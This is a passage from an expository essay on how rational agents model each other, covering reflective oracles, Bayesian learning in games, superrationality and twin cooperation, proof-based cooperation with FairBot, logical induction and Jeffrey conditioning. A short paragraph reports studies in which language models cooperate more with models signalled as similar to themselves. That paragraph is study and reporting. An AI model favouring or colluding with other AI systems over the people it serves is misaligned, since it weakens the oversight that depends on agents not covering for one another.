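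Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such programs at once. They then use it to build an agent that chooses between two acts, 0 and 1, with utilities that range from 0 to 1. The agent has a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

[EU(1) − EU(0) + 1] / 2

where EU(a) is the expected utility of act a. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the helper's probability exceeds 1/2, takes act 1 if the answer is yes, and takes act 0 if it is no. It never has to run the other players' programs, so it can't get stuck in a loop.

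Suppose Ruth and Sam are both agents of this kind, with heads as act 1 and a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If Sam plays heads with probability q, Ruth's expected utility is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so her helper outputs 1 with probability q. If q were greater than 1/2, Ruth would play heads for certain, so Sam would play tails for certain and q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, Ruth would play tails, so Sam would play heads and q would be 1. So q must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning Ruth plays heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, which can be consistent only if they are random, and not from an instruction in either program.

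The choices of such agents always form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is some reflective oracle that leads to it. Two drivers who have to choose a side of the road could both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random, depending on which oracle they share. This is a neat foundation for equilibrium, because the agents treat one another as ordinary parts of the world. But it covers agents who already have a correct description of the game and of each other's programs, and doesn't explain how agents could learn these things.

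### Beliefs that include other Bayesians

Leike and colleagues turned the idea into a theory of learning that covers every environment a program with a reflective oracle could produce, including those with other agents using the same oracle. Some programs run forever without giving an output, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle answers as though the missing probability belonged to the possible outputs. Every program then describes a complete environment, and a prior can give each one a positive probability.

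The resulting class includes the average of all its environments' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. It also includes the best policy for any environment in the class. An agent can't always find the best act by calculating expected utilities more and more precisely, because it might never discover that two acts are equally good. A single query to the oracle avoids this problem, since any answer will do if the acts are equally good. A Bayesian agent with beliefs over the class therefore considers other such agents possible, so it can have a grain of truth about another agent that is just as powerful.

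This also avoids Putnam's argument. A program with access to the oracle can be written to always output the bit to which a predictor assigns the lower probability. But the predictor gives that program some positive probability, so the predictor can make only a limited number of bad mistakes. After that, the predictor must give both bits a probability of exactly 1/2, and the program's output depends on the oracle's random answers.

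Wyeth and colleagues explain in a similar way why the impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's proof assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a definite strategy that only makes moves the random one would make with more than some fixed probability. The evil twin needs a definite strategy to oppose. With a reflective oracle, some random strategies have no such counterpart.

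Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that could be any number in a continuous range. The new theory allows only payoffs that a program can produce, which make up a vanishingly small share of that range. For those payoffs, the oracle can affect the players' beliefs just enough to make two acts exactly equal in value. The new theory changes which games the question applies to, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The change is reasonable for agents that are themselves programs, but the exact ties still depend on a very special set of beliefs.

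### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents also have to learn which game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. Agent 1, which wins when the pennies match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the time, but it could win every time by always playing heads. Agent 2 could win every time by learning agent 1's pattern and playing the opposite.

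Neither agent changes its routine, because each has a prior under which doing so would almost certainly end all future reward. Suppose agent 2 gives this outcome a probability of 99%. Its routine earns 1/3 of a point per round, while by its own credences changing would earn at most 0.01 per round on average. It therefore keeps to its routine and never sees evidence that would correct its belief. Its beliefs contain a grain of truth and it maximizes expected utility, but the two agents never reach an equilibrium.

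Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing under uncertainty. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. Agent 2 would draw "changing is harmless" about once in a hundred draws. It would then try something new and find that no disaster followed.

If all the agents use Thompson sampling over this class of environments, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1. This holds in any game that a computer could run, even if the agents don't know at first that other agents exist. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the agents need not learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

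The guarantee has a drawback, since agents that use Thompson sampling don't maximize expected utility by their own credences. If the disaster had been real, agent 2 would eventually have brought it on itself. The theorem compares an agent's performance with the best possible from its current position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can still count as doing well. Cautious Bayesian agents avoid that danger, but they may never learn enough to reach an equilibrium.

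Leike and colleagues also said that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian agents without Thompson sampling would reach an approximate equilibrium in a repeated game they already knew. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier paper had not proved this or constructed the necessary class of strategies, and they supply both the proof and the class. The players must know the game and have beliefs that cover every strategy a program with the shared oracle could carry out. They don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which the earlier paper had supposed was necessary.

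In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response. But a program with the oracle may not be able to carry out that response, so these players use one that depends on the oracle's random answers. The same methods apply to agents that have to predict their own future choices.

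### What a computer could do

No program can work out all of a reflective oracle's answers. But Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches each correct answer. Their program searches for answers in stages:

1. At stage k, it considers only the first k possible queries and gives each one a rough probability of a yes, in steps of 2^(−k).
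2. It checks these probabilities by running the programs in those queries for k steps and looking for violations of the oracle's rules.
3. If it finds none, it adds another query and makes the probabilities more precise. If no choice for the next stage passes the check, it goes back and revises earlier ones.

The program can return to each stage only finitely many times, so its choices at that stage eventually stop changing. But there is no general way to tell when that has happened, so at any moment the current guess might be nearly right or completely wrong. The oracle can therefore be computed in the limit, but this doesn't provide a usable algorithm or a way to know how long anyone would have to wait. Two agents that stopped the search at different times could also get different answers, and the proofs don't cover such agents.

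The players also have to use the same oracle. Two drivers crash if one's oracle leads to an equilibrium in which everyone keeps left and the other's leads to one in which everyone keeps right, even though each oracle answers consistently about agents that share it. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

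An agent can still learn to predict an opponent that doesn't use the oracle, since the class includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out. Sharing the oracle matters when both players are Bayesians of this kind and each must assign probabilities to the other's actions. The shared oracle then plays much the same role as the common prior in Aumann's theorem, and raises the same question of why two separate agents would share it.

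## Cooperation between agents that resemble or can read each other

Two players who forecast each other correctly can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and your payoff depends on both:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. They then get $1 each when they could have had $3.

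In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you know that the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same information and the same way of deciding. If you must both make the same choice, neither of you can receive $5 or $0, because those payoffs occur only when one player defects and the other cooperates. People disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), argues that cooperation is rational even between players who aren't copies of each other. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect. That choice would apply against all nineteen others, at the payoffs above. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19.

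Hofstadter thought that if reasoning settles what to do in his game, it must give the same answer to everyone who reasons well. Similarly, two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Each player can then ignore the outcomes in which some cooperate and others defect, compare the $57 each gets if everyone cooperates with the $19 each gets if everyone defects, and cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

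Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15. Some of the six had not followed his argument either. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

The argument has a gap even for perfect reasoners. It shows that they will all make the same choice, but someone who thinks defecting is rational can accept this and expect everyone to defect. To get from "we will all choose alike" to "I should cooperate", a player has to treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices and pick the option that would be the best news.

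### How much resemblance is enough

Suppose that, whichever act you choose, the other player does the same with probability q. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 7q is greater than 5, so q must be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting $1.40. At 60%, cooperating is worth $1.80 and defecting $2.60.

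It is easy to confuse q with how often two people make the same choice. Two strangers who each defect 90% of the time, independently, will make the same choice 82% of the time, but one who cooperates has only a 10% chance of meeting a cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability x when you cooperate and y when you defect, cooperating is better only when 3x is greater than 1 + 4y. For the strangers, x and y are both 10%, so cooperating is worth 30 cents on average and defecting $1.40.

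These calculations follow evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist replies that, as in Newcomb's problem, your credence p that the other player will cooperate should be the same whether you cooperate or defect. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so defecting is worth more for every p. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, lost sleep over this reasoning. He wanted to cooperate, but concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

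Hofstadter's answer is to imagine the other players' replies in sealed envelopes on your desk. When a child corrects her own answer from 49 to 39, she changes her opinion of what the other children's envelopes contain, but she doesn't think their contents have changed. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that a more favorable opinion of the contents is a reason to act. Twins who both cooperate each end up $2 richer than twins who both defect, but either cooperating twin would have gained another $2 by defecting alone.

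### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of learning on the evidential answer. A Bayesian agent usually has beliefs about its environment and treats its own acts as coming from outside it. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. A universe is a probability distribution over everything the agent will do and see. The agent therefore predicts both its own acts and its observations, and updates on both.

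Let w(λ|h) be the weight the agent gives to universe λ after a history h. When the agent chooses act a, universes in which that act was likely gain weight:

w(λ|h, a) = w(λ|h) × λ(a|h) / Σ w(λ′|h) × λ′(a|h)

where the sum runs over all the universes λ′ on the agent's list. The agent's probability of seeing e next is the average of the universes' predictions under the new weights:

ρ(e|h, a) = Σ w(λ|h, a) × λ(e|h, a)

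It follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to ρ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a 60% probability to the other player being its copy and 40% to the other being a stranger. It thinks that it and a stranger are each equally likely to cooperate or defect. It then gives 40% to both cooperating, 40% to both defecting, and 10% to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, the probability that the other does is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which is above 5/7. Neither player's move influences the other's in any of these universes, and the moves are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

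To measure the connection, Meulemans and colleagues split a universe λ into the agent's policy π and an environment ν, which contains the other players. The degree of similarity is

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

For mutual cooperation in the example, this is log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent and defects.

A LessWrong reader called the theory of *embedded universal predictive intelligence* "just" a mathematically rigorous evidential decision theory for agents that are part of the world. It resembles updateless decision theory, except that its agents update.

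### Why a simplicity prior favours copies

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Solomonoff's prior gives an agent a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that another agent is its copy. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program for a universe with two copies of an agent can describe the agent once and run it twice. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing one with two unrelated agents of this kind takes about 2,000.

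They prove that Solomonoff's prior connects agents with their environments, whatever programming language is used to define the prior. For any number of bits, there is a policy and an environment whose degree of similarity exceeds that number. The theorem guarantees only that such pairs exist, so an agent can't use it to work out how similar its actual opponent is.

The argument from description length is also weaker than it looks, because the copy has far more weight than any one unrelated agent but far less than all of them together. If the instruction "run the same agent again" takes 10 bits, the copy has roughly a thousandth of the prior weight of all possible strangers combined. Its share has the advantage of not shrinking as the agent becomes more complicated, but it is far below 5/7, and the agent would need evidence to raise it.

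Meulemans and colleagues show how play can supply this evidence. In their repeated dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and agents care only about the current round. An agent therefore cooperates once its credence that the other is a copy exceeds one half. Suppose two copies meet, and each starts with a 10% credence that the other is a copy, or odds of 1:9. At first both defect. If each round would rule out half of the strangers whose moves had matched until then, every matching round doubles the odds. After four rounds the odds are 16:9, and the two cooperate from then on.

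The outcome depends on the prior. If 20% of strangers would go on defecting forever against a defector, the odds can never rise above 5:9, and the copies defect forever. A standard agent can reach cooperation in the same way if its prior includes an environment that copies whatever it does. It then cooperates because it wrongly believes that its act causes the other player's. The arithmetic is much the same, so the new theory's advantage is a better reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

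### Embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that if they acted differently, everyone else's policy would stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution d over the universes that the known connections between the players allow. For instance, d might describe twins. All the players know d and use it only to judge acts they never take.

Let v be the real probabilities of what a player does and sees. The player judges an act a after history h by

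p(e|h, a) = v(e|h, a) if v(h, a) > 0

p(e|h, a) = d(e|h, a) otherwise

A set of policies is an embedded equilibrium if the universe it produces is one that the connections allow, and if every player's policy π satisfies

V(π, p) ≥ V(π′, p) for every other policy π′

where V is the expected reward. Suppose both twins cooperate, and d gives nearly all its probability to universes in which they act alike. A twin who considers defecting consults d, expects the other to defect too, and compares about $1 with $3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium of a single round, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If d instead keeps the other player's policy fixed, the definition gives the Nash equilibria again.

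Agents that are still learning have only their own beliefs to go by. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is best according to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens in actual play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come as close as one likes to such an equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game, on these assumptions:

- The agents see every move and know their own payoffs.
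- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, which here means that it gives positive weight to the real universe, including the agent itself.
- Each prior gives a positive probability to every act after every history.
- The agents always find the best response exactly.

If the agents also share the same prior, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, since copies that defect forever are also in a subjective equilibrium. Outside repeated games, agents may have to learn what rewards their actions bring, and any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. In matching pennies, for example, two agents kept to their routines because they feared disaster if they deviated. Meulemans and colleagues also need all the agents to share a reflective oracle or a similar device to give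 a broad prior its grain of truth.

### Cooperation by proof

Players that can read each other's programs can cooperate in a single round without using probabilities. The simplest method is to cooperate only with a program identical to one's own, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the two defect. Running the other program to predict its move also fails, as it did in matching pennies.

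Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. If a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

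1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. By the first program's code, if B has a proof, A is true. By the second program's code, if A has a proof, B is true.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3 just by analysing the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

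The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different formal systems. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get more than $3 from it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) accordingly shows that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium in the game where each player chooses a program to submit.

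FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning $3 when it could have earned $5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things in the world help us without responding to anything we do, such as a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse, and we don't usually owe them a favour in return. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a stronger system that assumes ordinary arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator and earns $5. No program does best against every opponent, however, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular feature of its code.

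These results show that agents can cooperate in a single round with logic and a reliable copy of the other program, without credences or a prior. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in real dilemmas. They point out that the exchange of code is perfectly reliable in their setting and that the searches for proofs might be impossibly long. They left the probabilistic version as an open problem. An agent that suspects the code is fake needs a way to weigh that risk, which proof alone does not provide.

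### Real similarity and false similarity

Even exact copies may not be similar enough for cooperation to be the better choice if they act partly at random. Suppose two copies share an inclination, equally likely to be towards cooperating or defecting, and each follows it 80% of the time. If one cooperates, the chance that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, just short of the 5/7 above which cooperating is better. If they follow the inclination 90% of the time, the chance rises to 82%, and cooperating is better.

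AI systems are the closest real cases, because many agents can run on one model. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. The models may have learned from human writing to favour their own kind, so they may cooperate without treating their own choices as evidence of what similar models will do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models. A model's choice may therefore be poor evidence of what another company's model will do.

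Similarity can also make cooperation harder by spreading doubt. Hofstadter describes a game, suggested by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people can each press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't press get nothing. If the other nineteen act independently, pressing becomes the better choice once each is more than about 11% likely to press. People who notice themselves hesitating have evidence that the others are hesitating too, which gives them another reason to press. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players might succumb to it faster than slow ones.

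A player who only looks like a twin can get $5 by defecting while the other cooperates. Suppose a fraction f of apparent twins are impostors who always defect, and the rest are perfect copies. A true twin can expect $3(1 − f) from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it should cooperate as long as impostors make up less than two-thirds of the population. Below that level, impostors do better than the twins they deceive, so there is always an incentive to fake the signs the twins rely on. The same calculation applies to choosing FairBot when some of the displayed code is fake.

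Repeated play offers some protection against an impostor that pretends to be a copy. In the learning example from Meulemans and colleagues, one mismatched move proves that the other player isn't a copy, because identical deterministic policies would have made the same move. An impostor that defects gains once and then meets only defection. If it cares enough about later rounds, it does better to keep cooperating, and then the deception does no harm.

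In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players see only a measure of how different their policies are, and can adopt rules such as "cooperate if the difference is below 1/2". These rules can support cooperation without revealing any code, but the possible outcomes depend on the measure. With some measures, there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. If copies always have the lowest difference, then under some further conditions the best equilibria give both players the same payoff.

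### When an agent knows its own reasoning

The tickle defence, which evidentialists use in the smoking lesion problem, can weaken their case for cooperating with a twin, because an agent that has already noticed its own inclination may learn nothing about its twin from the act that follows. If the agent has finished deliberating and is certain that both it and its twin will cooperate, the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

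Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap by treating certainty as the limit of beliefs that leave a tiny probability for other outcomes. If you assign that probability to both twins defecting, defecting is worth $1, and you should cooperate. If you assign it to you alone defecting by mistake, defecting is worth $5, and you should defect. Both sets of beliefs approach the same prediction about what will happen, so watching twins cooperate can never show which set is right. In an embedded equilibrium, the distribution d settles the question by assumption.

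These learning agents avoid the difficulty partly because they infer their own policy only from their past actions, much as they would infer a stranger's. A surprising action can therefore still teach them something. An agent that could read its own program and follow its reasoning to its conclusion would learn less from its actions.

A defender of cooperation can reply that a twin has to choose before the reasoning is finished. At that point, the twin may know exactly how both of them reason but not what their shared reasoning will recommend. Similarly, the schoolgirl who has not yet divided 507 by 13 can be sure that the other child will get the same answer as she does, while giving 39 and 49 some probability each.

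## Uncertainty about facts that only need more thought

Suppose the schoolgirl with the unfinished division gives 39 a credence of 0.7 and 49 a credence of 0.3. The axioms of probability don't allow this, because they require a credence of 1 in anything logically certain, and "507 divided by 13 is 39" is logically certain even if no one has done the division. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

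Probability theory requires a coherent person to be certain of every arithmetic fact, including those they haven't calculated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives this from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent person must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires a credence of 0 that it is. Yet anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would say 10%. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950.

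The Dutch book argument is just as strict. The schoolgirl will sell a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the answer is 39, so a bookmaker who has done the division can buy it and be certain to gain 30 cents. But he gains only because he knows something she doesn't, like someone who bets on a race after hearing the result.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that thinking can remove without any new observation. Suppose you know exactly which program a computer runs but are unsure of its output. If the program works out whether a distant digit of pi is even, your uncertainty is logical, and you only have to calculate. You would have to look at the coin if the program's input instead depended on a coin toss you didn't see.

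Agents that reason about each other's computations face this uncertainty all the time. If Ruth has Sam's program and knows its input, his move in matching pennies follows by logic, so if her probabilities were coherent, she would be certain of his move without running the program. In practice, she may have to choose long before she could finish running it. A predictor in Newcomb's problem and an agent that wonders what its own program will decide are in the same position. Dai's updateless agents also need probabilities for such facts.

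In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed enforcing the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication. The schoolgirl then breaks no rule, but she still has no guidance on choosing her credences before she has a proof. Mathematicians need that guidance too. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, it was tempting to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but Bayes' theorem gave no way to calculate how much more confident to be.

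### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute approached the problem by weakening the Dutch book condition. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language and must buy or sell shares in the statement at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every statement provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

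The traders are programs that use all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. They have to be efficient, meaning that a trader's running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose one of them buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It has paid a net $2.47. Its shares in "1 + 1 = 2" are worth $4, and it will owe at most $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, so it is at least 53 cents ahead.

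On any day, a trader's holdings have a range of possible values, depending on which combination of true and false statements holds among those that fit the proofs published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor.

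Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and gains 50 cents every day afterwards. The market fails the criterion because those gains never stop. A market that corrected the price on day 200 could still pass, because the trader's gains would stop. The schoolgirl's 30-cent mistake therefore doesn't violate the criterion, but making the same kind of mistake forever would.

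It also covers statements that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each pays $5 for shares that must together be worth at least $10.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm starts by setting prices against a single trader. Suppose the trader wants to buy 7 − 10p shares in a statement when its price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling. The trader would buy two shares at 50 cents and sell two at 90 cents, but would do nothing at 70 cents, so the algorithm sets the price at 70 cents. If the trader still wants to buy at $1, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where no purchase can make a profit.

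With many statements, the trader's demand for one can depend on the prices of all the others. A rule can raise the price of whatever the trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader can't profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to them that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

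Two more steps extend this to every efficient trader:

1. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than that amount. Any trader that could exploit the market could also do so on some finite budget.
2. It adds the budgeted traders together into one large firm, bringing in more of them each day. The firm exploits the market if any of its members does.

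The algorithm then sets its prices against the firm. The firm can't exploit them, so no efficient trader can.

### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the results are proved by showing that a trader would grow rich if the result were false. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

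A program could do that much by waiting for each proof. More usefully, the inductor can become confident in claims before it has time to prove them. If an efficient procedure can list true, provable claims, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a program might provably always print 0, 1 or 2, but take far more than n days to run on input n. For large n, the inductor's price on day n for the claim "on input n it prints 0, 1 or 2" is still close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of his others.

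When no efficient method can find a pattern in a series of statements, the inductor's prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. If the late digits of pi are as hard to predict as they look, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Ruth could use both results in a long series of games against Sam's program. If the program always plays heads, she will come to expect heads before she could have run it. If its moves look random to her, she will learn how often it plays heads.

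If the axioms leave a statement undecided, its price stays strictly between $0 and $1. Such statements can therefore represent unknown observations, and the inductor's limiting prices predict them at least as well as Solomonoff's prior, up to a constant factor.

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. One example is "Today's price for this statement is below 80 cents." The statement is true if the price is below 80 cents, so traders buy, and false otherwise, so they sell. Over a long series of such statements, the price gets so close to 80 cents that the traders, whose orders have to change smoothly with the price, can't tell which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids a similar paradox by answering at random.

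### What the guarantees leave open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by trying one list of them after another, and it spends computation on all statements alike, not just those that matter for a decision.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. So the criterion does not determine what the schoolgirl's credence in 39 should be this afternoon, and two inductors may assign it different probabilities. The criterion supports 10% for a digit of pi only as the value that such prices approach over a long series.

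No computable method can have credences that are consistent in the limit and also approach certainty in every true general law about numbers as it checks that the law holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, a logical inductor becomes confident that no proof up to any length it can specify will derive a contradiction in arithmetic, but its credence that arithmetic is consistent never reaches 1.

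In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow from something impossible. Functional decision theory needs such beliefs to evaluate what would happen if a program gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can use logical induction to estimate how likely its program is to choose one box, but that estimate does not by itself show what would be in that box if the program chose both.

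### Changing credences without an observation

Demski thinks logical induction is relevant even to Bayesians who don't care about mathematics. The inductor changes its probabilities as it computes for longer, without conditioning on anything it has observed. If it is a good model of rational belief, conditionalization can't be the only rational way to change one's mind. Richard Jeffrey had reached the same conclusion decades earlier, without considering logical uncertainty, and called his view radical probabilism.

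The Dutch book argument for conditionalization makes two assumptions that Jeffrey rejected. The first is that a person's credences changed because they became certain of some statement. The second, which Skyrms also noted, is that they had a fixed rule, known in advance, for responding to it. Someone who says "if I saw a proof of that, I'd have to think about it" has no such rule for a bookie to exploit.

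A bettor who understood such people better than they understand themselves could still win their money. Demski replies that this would be unfair for the same reason as a bet with the bookmaker who has already done the division. It is hard to say exactly which bettors are fair, since a person's later credences might be calculable from facts already known. Logical induction gives a precise answer by allowing every trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently and treating the market as flawed only if one of them can make unlimited gains.

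### A cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey's best-known example, which Yablo (2026) quotes in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, drops only the first assumption. Someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, their credences are 0.30 for green, 0.30 for blue and 0.40 for violet. Afterwards, their credences are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but they can't name any statement they have become certain of that would explain the change.

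Jeffrey's rule carries the change over to other beliefs. For a hypothesis H and a set of alternatives X₁, X₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true,

new P(H) = Σ new P(Xᵢ) × old P(H|Xᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cloth has an 80% chance of being from a certain workshop if it is green, 40% if it is blue and 10% if it is violet. The credence that it came from the workshop was

0.30 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.40

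and after the look it is

0.70 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.665

If the person had become certain of green, the rule would have given 0.8, as conditionalization does. The rule requires the credences conditional on each colour to stay the same, a condition called rigidity. People who know in advance how they will respond have to satisfy rigidity to avoid a Dutch book.

Jeffrey's rule uses the person's final credences for the colours, which combine what the candlelight showed with what the person thought before, so the order of changes matters. Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, each have a 50% chance of coming to a party and make the same choice 80% of the time. After one hint about Beth, your credence is 60% that she will come and 56% that Ann will. A second hint then raises your credence for Ann to 60%, which raises Beth's to 62%. If the hints had come in the opposite order, Ann would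 have ended at 62% and Beth at 60%.

Pearl recommended recording the strength of the evidence instead. His method, called virtual evidence, assigns a relative likelihood to each alternative without specifying what was observed. Each hint about the sisters has a likelihood ratio of 3:2, and applying both, in either order, takes each sister to 66%. For the cloth, dividing the new credences by the old ones gives likelihoods in the ratio 56:20:3 for green, blue and violet. A friend who trusts the first person's look but started with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 can multiply by these numbers and normalize to get 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. Copying the first person's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 would have ignored the friend's own reasons for expecting violet.

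This is also a convenient way to use experts. In Demski's example, someone asks friends to help decide whether an ancient object was made on Earth or by aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4:1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours aliens by 2:1. If the two judgements are independent, together they favour Earth by 2:1, so prior odds of 3:1 for Earth become 6:1. The person asking can work this out without understanding either expert's evidence.

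### The limits on a change of mind

According to Jeffrey, a person with no rule for responding may go from almost any set of credences to almost any other in a single step, but can't raise a credence from 0. The other constraints apply to the series of changes. For example, credences must eventually settle, because otherwise a bookmaker could keep buying low and selling high.

Conservation of expected evidence also holds. Suppose a woman's credence in rain on Sunday is 0.6, but she expects her credence on Friday to be 0.5 on average. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains on Sunday. He also pays her 50 cents for a promise to give him, on Friday, one cent for each percentage point of her credence that day. On Friday he collects that money and uses it to buy back the ticket, which she now values at the same amount. He keeps 10 cents whatever her credence is by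 then.

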